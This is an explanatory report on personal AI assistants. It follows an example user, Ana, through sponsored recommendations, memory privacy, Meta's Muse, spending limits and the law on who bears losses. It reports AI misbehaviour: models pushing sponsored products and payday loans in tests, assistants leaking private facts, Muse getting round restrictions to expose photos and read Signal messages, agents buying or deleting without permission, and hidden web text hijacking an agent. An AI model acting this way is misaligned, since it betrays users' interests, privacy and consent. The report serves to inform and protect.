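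A provider with its own shop could promote its products without mentioning sponsorship, by putting them in the top row or giving them a badge. In the imitation shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. A brokerage could promote its own investment funds the same way, and the badge would also influence other companies' agents.

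Advertising could also become harder to see. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes that brands bid for influence over some of a model's internal units, with more units producing a stronger recommendation. The auction would balance the platform's revenue against the quality of the answer for the user, much as λ does. The scheme is only a proposal, but under it there would be no separate advertisement to label.

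The commercial incentive already exists. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that people would be able to buy products inside ChatGPT. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertising to agents through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. None of this proves that a provider has made its assistant recommend worse products. The evidence of harm above comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the instructions, including those for the chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books.

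When the customer in the flight test asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent. For two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53 percent to zero. A flight at twice the price is hard to recommend once both prices are side by side. Ana could ask for the same table when she compares insurance plans, although it would include only the plans the agent chose to show her.

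A table is less useful when the sponsored product itself is harmful. In another test, the instructions told the models to promote three payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, and the user said they were in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted such loans in 96 percent of trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues think neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would prevent this, so developers would have to train their models to refuse.

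## What the profile reveals, and to whom

Much of Ana's profile is useful to her assistant but could harm her if an insurer, a landlord or a former partner learned what was in it.

### Who can learn from it

The company that runs the assistant has the most access. Its software reads the profile to answer the user's questions, and its employees could read it too unless something prevents them. Users decide very little of what goes into the profile. *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of memory in five commercial assistants (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), cites earlier research that found ChatGPT had created 96 percent of its memory entries without a request from the user.

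Connected services and merchants learn about the user from the assistant's requests. If Ana's assistant asks an insurer for a health plan starting on 1 July, the insurer can guess that she has just lost her cover at work. A merchant may have its own agent, which can ask questions and remember the answers. *Loose Lips* (2026) tests conversations between two agents, each with its own user's memories. The second agent may represent a landlord in one conversation and a psychiatrist in the next.

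If people in a household share an account, one person's questions can bring up another's secrets. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several users, treats a single shared agent as exposing every fact to everyone. In the other systems it tested, the average rate at which facts reached the wrong user ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 percent, depending on the type of fact.

Courts can demand a profile as evidence, and may be able to do so even after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September.

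A profile helps intruders because it summarises years of messages they would otherwise have to search. Hostile instructions in a web page or email may also lead an assistant to disclose private information without anyone breaking in.

The people who write to Ana never agreed to be included in her profile. It may contain her sister's troubles, her friends' addresses and a former colleague's complaints about the boss, and none of these people can open Ana's settings to see what it holds about them.

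### Facts that nobody stated

A profile can reveal things that it does not contain. Suppose an advertiser wants to know which customers have lost their salaries, and 5 percent of them have, so the odds for any one customer are 1 to 19. Ana's commuting payments have stopped, which is five times as common among people without a salary. She has asked about buying her own health insurance, which is eight times as common, and switched to a cheaper phone plan, which is twice as common. If the clues are independent within each group, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio:

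(1/19) × 5 × 8 × 2 = 80/19

The chance that she has lost her salary rises from 5 percent to 80/99, or 81 percent, although none of the records mentions her job. Deleting the question about insurance, the strongest clue, would lower the chance only to 34 percent. These figures are invented, and real clues often overlap, which would make the estimate less certain. Similar reasoning can reveal an illness from pharmacy visits and low-salt recipes, or political views from donations and newspaper subscriptions.

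Language models can draw such conclusions without a list of ratios. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work showing that models can infer a wide range of personal attributes from text such as forum posts. In the sycophancy study with 38 students, models could sometimes infer a student's politics very accurately. *MemJoin*, the benchmark in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), concerns private facts that emerge across separate sessions.

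A reply may also reveal a memory without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, from another model's output, whether that other model's context had included a particular memory. If Ana's assistant writes differently when it has her medical history, a reader with enough examples might learn to recognise the difference.

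Consent does little to prevent this harm. Ana may have agreed to share each record, but she could not easily have foreseen what the records would reveal together. A wrong inference can also do harm. At 81 percent, nearly one in five people with records like Ana's would still have a salary, and a lender might turn them down anyway.

### A fact in the wrong setting

Suppose Ana's sister, Clara, emails to say that she is depressed and would like to stay for August. Ana asks her assistant to write to the landlord for permission. Under the theory of contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If the assistant mentioned Clara's depression, it would be telling a landlord something she had shared with her sister in confidence. The landlord needs to know that a guest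 is coming and for how long, but not why. If Clara had instead asked Ana to find her a doctor, the same fact would belong in the message, so the assistant cannot rely on a list of forbidden topics.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make this distinction. The researchers, all at Meta, invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, on topics such as money, health, housing and relationships. A model received all of one person's facts as memories and then wrote messages for about 45 tasks. For example, a message asking a financial adviser to help one man with investments should include his income but not his high blood pressure, while the reverse is true for a medical appointment.

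GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in each message by answering as three people, one strict about privacy, one moderate and one relaxed. The researchers counted only the facts on which all three agreed. Each model wrote every message five times, and DeepSeek-R1 checked which facts each version revealed.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
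| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In the middle column, a fact counts as leaked if it appears even once in any of the five versions of any message where it does not belong. The column therefore does not show how often a message contains a leak. This strict standard suits a personal assistant, since Ana cannot take back a disclosure, but it makes the rates look high. GPT-4o leaked the least, partly because it shared less of everything, including what the recipient needed.

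Leaks accumulate with use. Writing each message once, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. With five attempts at each message, it had leaked 25.1 percent after 40 tasks. If every fact had been equally likely to leak on each attempt, the total would have reached about 40 percent, so some facts are evidently more prone to leaking than others. Chance also matters, because the same request could expose different facts each time.

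Models tended to choose the right subject to share but the wrong details. An assistant might correctly tell a financial adviser about Ana's finances but include a debt the adviser did not need to know about. Instructions to protect privacy did not help much, because models responded by sharing nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The test has several weaknesses. GPT-5 supplied the correct answers and was also tested, which may have favoured it. The models received every memory at once, whereas many products retrieve only a few. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that some of the memories make sense only when read together, and that the released data lack labels for many cases, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The paper mainly uses *PersistBench* (2026) instead, a later benchmark with more self-contained memories.

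Later work suggests that training can reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had leaked about 26 percent of the facts in *CIMemories* after 48 tasks, while a version trained for contextual integrity stayed below 5 percent. Training for other purposes can increase leaks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* found a related problem in which models that followed a user's style and other preferences more closely were also more likely to apply them where they did not belong. For example, an assistant might use Ana's favourite jokes in a letter to a court.

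### What commercial assistants keep and show

The tests above used models with invented memories. Jarin and colleagues instead audited the free versions of five products in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users with 83 personal attributes and discussed these attributes with each assistant while asking for ordinary help. They chose unusual attributes so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess.

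| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts shown in the memory settings | Correct answers before full deletion | Correct answers after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The first two columns are shares of the 83 attributes, and the last two are shares of the assistant's replies to direct questions. "Before full deletion" means the researchers had deleted the chats but not the memory. ChatGPT evidently stored about twice as much as it showed, so a user who corrected every visible entry would have missed about half of what it had stored. Claude stored the least but kept all the financial facts. Anthropic announced its protections for sensitive topics in August, after these tests.

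Pasted text made the assistants store more. When a document contained a phrase such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65 percent of the facts and Claude 47 percent. Claude had stored no email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of those in the pasted documents.

Deletion worked well for Gemini and Claude in this test but hardly changed Copilot's answers. With the pasted documents, however, Copilot's rate after deletion was only 2 percent, and Gemini's was 8 percent. This inconsistency makes it hard to tell whether the facts survived permanently. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deleting the facts, and a provider may take longer to clear every copy. Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses, especially about common facts such as having a partner.

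The audit also tested whether an assistant would send its memories to someone else. Only Gemini sent emails without further help. It disclosed the requested fact in 31.9 percent of attempts, and 71 percent of the attributes reached the recipient at least once, including a home address, immigration status and details of a miscarriage. The audit used prompts written to draw these facts out, so an ordinary email would probably reveal much less.

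### What Meta promises about Muse

Meta gives each user their own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, to keep other users' agents away from that user's data. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate areas within it. Muse works in one and handles web pages and other untrusted material there. The other contains the user's more sensitive data and the safety software. Another agent, the Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary.

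Muse can log in to a website without seeing the password, because other software supplies it. For purchases, Link gives Muse a one-time card number instead of Ana's real one. These measures protect her password and card number, but Muse can still read the information in any account it can open, such as her bank balance.

The Sentinel compares what Muse does and sends with the permissions the user has granted, which is different from checking contextual integrity. If Ana has allowed Muse to email her landlord, a message about Clara's depression could fall within its permissions, and Ana would have to notice the problem when she approved it.

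Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, says that the virtual machine also sends the company limited data for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (reports on how the software is working).

Meta says it does not share Muse conversations, or data in the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is a policy, not a technical guarantee, so users have to trust Meta to follow it. The policy also does not cover what a shop learns when Muse buys something there.

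Meta's November announcement, *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), says the company may use interactions to improve its AI unless users turn that setting off. Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages. It also removes certain details, such as names and phone numbers, but the remaining details may still identify someone. Users can view and edit what Muse remembers, or reset it to delete all their Muse data.

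The strongest protection is a "Muse Confidential VM," which Meta promised in September for later in the year. A key that only the user holds would encrypt the whole virtual machine. *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article, reports that Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, is designing it, and that Meta has promised independent audits without giving a date. Meta did not mention the VM in its November account of Muse's protections, so it had probably not shipped by then.

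### What happened in use

Meta employees said in internal posts seen by Reuters that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission before its launch. When one employee asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes Meta's Vishal Shah as saying that nobody could rule out mistakes. Meta had delayed the product in April to make it more secure.

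In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about Muse's unwanted behaviour since its launch, in an investigation that The Straits Times carried as *Not a-Muse-d!*. One employee was discussing fishing weather when Muse told him that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He said he had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances were someone else's. Meta said that the model had made up, or hallucinated, many such messages and that the company had already fixed them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If they were, Muse had failed to keep users' data separate.

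The evidence about Signal is stronger. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she did not recall letting it access. Reuters then reproduced this access with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications, and on an Apple laptop it used accessibility and screenshot tools. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Encryption protects a message on its way to Ana's phone, but an assistant with access to the phone can read it on arrival, and the sender would have no way of knowing.

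Meta replied that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. It also told Ars Technica that employees test versions that differ from the public one, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*. That makes the employees' posts weaker evidence about the public product, but it does not explain the tests that outsiders helped to run. Apple has since closed the route that Muse used on its laptops.

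Security researchers at the company NebuSec tested the isolation directly and found flaws that exposed a user's conversations, memories and stored credentials, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published its findings, and there is no sign that anyone had exploited them. NebuSec did not demonstrate access to other users' machines, which is modest evidence that the separation between users works. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta had also rushed to fix a flaw just before the launch. That flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases.

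### Four ways to protect a profile

| Method | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing: the model and profile stay on Ana's device | The provider, breaches of its servers, and court orders to the provider | Theft of the device, other people who use it, and anything the assistant sends out |
| Encrypted computing: the provider's hardware keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator | The provider's staff and a compromised host machine | Flaws in the assistant itself, and messages it sends |
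| Data minimisation: the assistant stores less | Everyone, for facts it never kept | Inference from the remaining facts, and worse advice |
| Deletion: the provider removes stored facts | Later leaks from the provider's records | Copies that others received, trained models, and incomplete deletion |

Local processing gives the provider the least information, but a phone can run only a fairly small model. If the phone sends difficult questions to a larger model in the cloud, it also sends the relevant parts of the profile. Jarin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the device keeps the most sensitive memories and sends out only an obscured version of them.

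Encryption usually protects data in storage or in transit, but software has to decrypt the data to use them. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, confidential computing also protects data in use by isolating them in the processor and encrypting the computer's memory. Meta's planned key would help much less if the language model still ran on an unprotected computer.

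Data minimisation depends on what the software classifies as private. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) tests privacy-aware memory on 1,000 invented users by separating identifying information, such as account details, from harmless preferences. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants that withheld passport numbers still stored facts about health, sex and traumatic events, so protecting identifiers is not enough. Ana's assistant could minimise better by storing "can afford to lose $5,000 until the end of next year" instead of her rent, her savings and the reason she left her job. It would still record how much risk she could take, but a leak would reveal less.

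None of the four methods stops an authorised assistant from sharing information with the wrong person. To prevent that, the assistant has to judge the setting correctly, or Ana has to read the message before it goes out.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as their economic situation, health or preferences, which clearly covers a digital twin. People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data under Article 15, require it to correct mistakes under Article 16 and, with exceptions, require it to erase the data under Article 17. Stricter rules apply to data about health, politics and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly, so a company cannot avoid them by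 inferring an illness instead of asking about it.

The right of access covers more than what a product displays in its memory settings. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose all information about a user that can influence an assistant, and to ensure that deleted facts no longer affect its answers. Britain's data-protection regulator acknowledged in draft guidance that correcting or erasing a fact in a model's weights might require retraining or deleting the model.

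Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a law authorises them, a contract makes them necessary or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Britain relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, except for decisions that use sensitive data.

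These rules fit an insurer that automatically rejects Ana because her data suggest she has no income, but they fit her own assistant less well. If she has explicitly authorised it to trade, Article 22 probably does not prevent a trade based on an outdated profile. Her right to correct the profile would be more useful, if she noticed the mistake in time.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. If Ana lives in California, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets her see and correct the personal information that covered businesses hold about her, including inferences used to build a profile. Her right to delete covers only information that a business collected from her, so the business may not have to delete its inferences about her.

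People who write to a user in Europe also have rights under the GDPR. If Ana and Clara lived there, Ana could normally let an assistant read Clara's emails, because the regulation exempts purely personal and household activities. That exemption does not cover the company providing the assistant, so Clara could ask the company for a copy of her data, but she would first have to find out that it had any. Meta says it does not store information about non-users in a way that lets it reasonably identify whose it is. This protects Clara from being profiled, but it could defeat her request, because under Article 11 a company that cannot identify a person's data need not provide a copy unless she supplies enough information to find it.

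## Spending limits, approvals and who bears a loss

Correcting a profile does not bring back money an assistant has already spent. Ana's chance of recovering it depends largely on whether she authorised the payment, which can be hard to establish when she wrote a single sentence and the software handled everything else.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ana asks Muse to buy a laptop for her new business for less than $900. Muse compares models, picks one for $840 and asks for her approval before buying it. According to Stripe, which runs Link, users approve each purchase's total in the chat.

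| Step | What shows that Ana consented | What limits the agent | Whether she can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives the instruction | Her message | The $900 figure, if software enforces it | Yes, by cancelling |
| Muse picks a laptop | Nothing yet | The apps and sites she lets it use | Yes, except for anything it has told the shops |
| Ana approves $840 | Her reply in the chat | The total she approved | Yes, until Muse pays |
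| Muse pays | The payment record, read together with her reply | At some shops, a one-time card | Only through the shop, Link or a payment dispute |
| The laptop arrives | Nothing further | Nothing further | Usually, if the shop accepts returns |

Meta also gives users an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, which would help Ana trace the purchase later. If she checks only the total when she approves, she will notice a price of $1,150 but not that an $840 laptop is the wrong one.

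At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with a method Ana has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase she approved. (Meta's launch announcement mentions the one-time card without this distinction.) A card limited to $840 cannot pay a $1,150 bill, and a thief who copied its number after the purchase could not use it. But the card does not stop Ana from paying for a bad laptop.

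Once Muse has paid, Ana needs other people to reverse the purchase. Meta says Link's purchase protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and free returns, with a return guarantee on eligible purchases. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, found that the documents for these protections did not fully match the product Meta launched, so Ana should read the terms before she relies on them.

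### What a signed mandate proves

An assistant at the fourth level of delegation buys without asking, so there is no approval in a chat to show what Ana wanted. Her bank may see what the agent spent but not what she authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

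In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to supply the missing evidence. It relies on mandates, digital records that a user signs with a secret cryptographic key. A shop or bank can use the matching public key to check that Ana's key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

If Ana is present for the purchase, she signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions, such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent may buy only what meets them. The card network and her bank then receive a payment mandate showing that an agent took part and whether she was present.

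With an intent mandate capped at $900, Ana could prove that a charge of $1,150 broke her instructions. But the mandate would count against her if the agent bought a useless laptop for $880, because it shows that she authorised a purchase at that price. A valid signature does not prove that she read the terms, that she was the one holding her unlocked phone, or that the laptop was a wise purchase. Software can check "under $900" exactly, but "suitable for work" requires a judgement about Ana, which comes from her profile.

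### Alerts and ceilings

Suppose a faulty agent makes a $40 purchase every hour from 11 p.m., and Ana has asked for an alert when spending passes $100. The third purchase triggers the alert while she is asleep, and the agent spends $320 before 7 a.m. If she had instead set a $100 ceiling, the payment system would have refused the third purchase and she would have lost $80.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for spending ceilings in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. Their evidence is what users say about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 and kept those that described first-hand experience. For each one, GPT-5 mini identified something the writer valued, such as affordability or privacy, the part of the agent it concerned,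 and whether the writer got it. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts.

Writers got what they valued in 54.6 percent of these posts, but in only 35.3 percent of the 9,483 posts about what the agent consumed and what that cost, the lowest figure for any of the 18 parts of the agent in the study. Most of this spending is for running the agent's language model, not for what the agent buys. One user discovered they were paying for 48 automatic schedule checks a day. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens per message, but messages still exceeded 100,000.

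Ma and colleagues conclude that an alert only reports a decision the agent has already made, and that agents should have a spending ceiling they cannot exceed. They also want each bill to show what triggered every charge. Costs frustrated many of these writers, but the study cannot show how common the problem is, because the writers were early adopters, one person could account for many posts, and people may write about a bill mainly when it shocks them. The study also did not test whether a ceiling would help. Still, the argument applies at least as strongly to purchases, and some users were already setting their agents up to make them. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent.

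A spending limit also takes less of the user's attention than repeated approvals. OpenClaw users complained about having to approve steps they had already authorised, and about approval requests that appeared on a machine nobody was watching. They were happier with limits they had set beforehand and records they could read afterwards.

A spending limit has to be enforced outside the language model, because a model can misread or ignore a number in its prompt. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes one design for cryptocurrency payments, in which the agent can request a payment but cannot sign it. Separate software first applies eight fixed checks, including a limit per payment, an overall budget, a list of permitted recipients and a minimum balance. It reads the amount from the payment itself rather than relying on the agent's description. If a payment fails any check, the request goes to the user's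 device. Raising a limit requires a fingerprint or other biometric confirmation. Wang acknowledges that the protection is worthless if the agent can reach the signing function by another route.

Ana would need several of these checks together. A limit of $900 per purchase would still let an agent spend $9,000 over ten purchases. Even an overall budget can fail if two $900 requests arrive at once when $1,000 is left, because each fits the budget on its own. The software has to reserve the money for one before it evaluates the other. A minimum balance could protect the money she needs for living expenses, though she would have to lower the minimum by $2,500 each month as she spent that money.

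Wang hypothesises that the checks will block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating no more than 5 percent of legitimate ones, and sets out how to test this. If the hypothesis is right, up to one in ten unauthorised payments could still get through.

Simpler spending limits already exist. Some British bank accounts support variable recurring payments, for which the customer sets a maximum per payment and per period, and the bank refuses any payment that would exceed either limit. Ana could also give her agent a separate account with $900 and no overdraft, an approach that Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* suggests.

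### Losses so far

There is little public evidence of personal agents losing large sums of their users' money. In a small, well-documented case from February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen without asking him, for $31 including delivery and fees. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short. Bill Nguyen's unexpected computer probably cost much more, though he did not object to the purchase.

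Agents have also caused damage that didn't involve payments. Axios reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted files belonging to Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email. These cases show that agents sometimes act without permission, but not how often. Many users may also not notice small losses or not bother to report them. The legal disputes below therefore mostly concern losses that lawyers and banks expect.

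### When the agent spends too much

Suppose Ana gives a different agent her bank login and asks it to stay under $900, but nothing enforces the limit. The agent pays $1,150 for a laptop.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what a customer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers from a bank account, including debit card payments. A customer whose card or password is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she takes over 60 days to report unauthorised transfers that appear on a statement.

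A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone she gave her card or login to, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the regulation's official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them. If the same reasoning applies to software, Ana bears the whole $1,150. She also has the laptop, so it would be hard to argue that she received no benefit.

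The comparison with a co-worker is imperfect, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might decide that the agent was a tool and Ana made the payment herself, or that the agent's provider was the person to whom she gave her login. She would probably lose either way. Her case would be better if the agent had found her card number in an old email, because she would not have given the agent the number. Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026) also suggests that Regulation E may not fit neatly when a customer has shared her own login, and no court or regulator appears to have settled the question.

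Banks have tried to settle who bears a loss through their contracts. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that Wells Fargo's agreement, from 24 November 2026, treats transactions by an authorised agent as the customer's own. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* quotes a Citi spokesperson, who told TechCrunch that customers who give outside agents access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". Customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability.

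The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, limits the effect of these clauses. It does not allow a contract to waive the consumer's rights, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the law classes a transfer as unauthorised, the bank therefore cannot make Ana pay for it just because its terms call it authorised. The terms could still discourage her from making a claim, and the bank could use them as evidence that she knew what she was permitting.

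A separate rule limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It too is unlikely to help someone who willingly handed over the card. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 Alabama case, a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held that the use was not unauthorised. An American court could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent that exceeded a $900 limit.

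Ana has better arguments under European law. In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form she had agreed with her bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and a record that someone used her credentials does not necessarily prove that she consented. She may have to bear the first £35 or €50, or the whole loss if she broke the bank's security rules deliberately or through gross negligence. It is unsettled whether giving an agent her password counts as either, and the answer may depend on how clearly the bank had warned her.

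Another European rule suits standing instructions well. If a customer authorises a card payment without agreeing the exact amount, and the seller charges more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks. Lawmakers wrote the rule for cases such as hotel and car-hire bills. Ana's signed limit of $900 would be good evidence of what she expected, but the bank could argue that her agent had agreed to the exact amount on her behalf.

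### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Now suppose the agent stays within its limit and pays $880 for a laptop that cannot run Ana's accounting software. She told it in March which program she uses, but it retrieved the wrong entry from her profile.

She authorised this payment, so rules about unauthorised transfers do not protect her. American banks say customers may have to pay for charges that result from a misunderstood instruction, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target's customer agreement likewise treats purchases by an AI agent as authorised by the customer.

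Ana would also struggle to argue that she never agreed to buy the laptop. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human has reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Legislators wrote both laws around 2000 with much simpler programs in mind, and did not have to consider software that chooses between products by guessing its user's tastes.

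The state law lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person acts promptly. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page could use this rule. The rule does not clearly cover a mistake by the person's own agent, and a court might ask why the shop should pay for a mistake by software that Ana chose.

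Her best remedy is usually to return the laptop. In Britain and the EU, she would have 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason, though not a flight or a hotel room for a fixed date. American shops set their own return policies, with few exceptions. Payment companies can choose to cover some of the losses that returns don't. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card company that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents.

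Ana could also claim against the agent's provider, since its software made the mistake. The provider's terms would probably disclaim liability for most of the loss, though consumer law limits such disclaimers to an extent that varies by place. Ana would have to prove what she had told the agent and that the provider had been careless or broken a promise. Few lawyers would take the case over a laptop she could return. An investment loss might be large enough to justify hiring one, but the mistake would be harder to prove, because a portfolio can lose money even when it suits its owner.

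### When a seller deceives the agent

In a third case, the agent buys a new $700 laptop from a fake shop, and it never arrives. Ana's rights depend on how the agent paid.

If she paid with an American credit card, she can dispute the charge because the seller never delivered the goods, normally by writing to the card company within 60 days of the statement. In Britain, the card company can be liable alongside the seller for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. A debit card offers less legal protection in the United States, though she may still get a refund under the card network's own rules. A bank transfer is the riskiest, because a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised under Regulation E just because the seller lied.

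An agent that chooses the payment method also chooses its user's legal protection. NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders have warned that agents might direct shoppers to payment methods with weaker protections, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. The article advises shoppers to choose the method themselves and to keep a record of their instructions and approvals along with the receipt.

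Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000. The scheme covers frauds that deceive a consumer into paying. If Ana never saw the fake shop and it deceived only her agent, her bank could argue that nobody had deceived her. Losing her protection because she had delegated the purchase would be odd, but the rules do not clearly cover this case.

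It is harder to say who bears the loss if hidden text on a web page makes Ana's agent send $700 to a criminal's account. The criminal has in effect taken control of the agent, as a thief does with a stolen card, and a transfer by a thief is unauthorised under Regulation E. But Ana gave the agent her login willingly, so her bank would rely on the exclusion for people she had trusted with it. Under30CEO reports that Citi's new terms make customers responsible even when an outside tool is hacked or leaks a password. It is unknown whether a court would enforce that clause.

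Ana's position would be clearer if a genuine seller's chatbot had made a false promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A business will find it hard to deny responsibility for what its software tells customers.

### Whether Ana may send an agent at all

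Her bank or a shop may prefer to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how three of the largest American banks limited outside agents in autumn 2026. Citi does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only data with certain providers. Bank of America is restricting their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments, and believes a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase cited the danger of thousands of "rogue agents". EURweb reports that PNC prohibits transactions by outside agents unless it has specifically allowed them, and that Charles Schwab has taken steps to block unauthorised agents that try to move clients' funds.

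The banks have a real security problem, since they cannot easily tell a legitimate agent from a hijacked one. They also stand to lose a great deal of money if agents move customers' cash elsewhere. According to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent, while the average American checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

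Moving $20,000 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 3.3 percent would earn Ana an extra $640 a year. A ban on agents protects her from bad transfers, but it also helps the bank keep deposits that could earn her more elsewhere. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and that the Apollo economist thinks banks could have less money to lend if many low-interest deposits left. Both are reasons to move carefully, but neither justifies making customers approve transfers by hand indefinitely if a safer way to delegate exists.

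British and EU banks generally have to accept payment orders from a licensed payment initiation provider that has the customer's explicit consent. An agent's developer would need such a licence or a licensed partner, and the customer would often still have to confirm payments with her bank. American law has no equivalent right to pay through an outside provider.

#### Amazon and Perplexity

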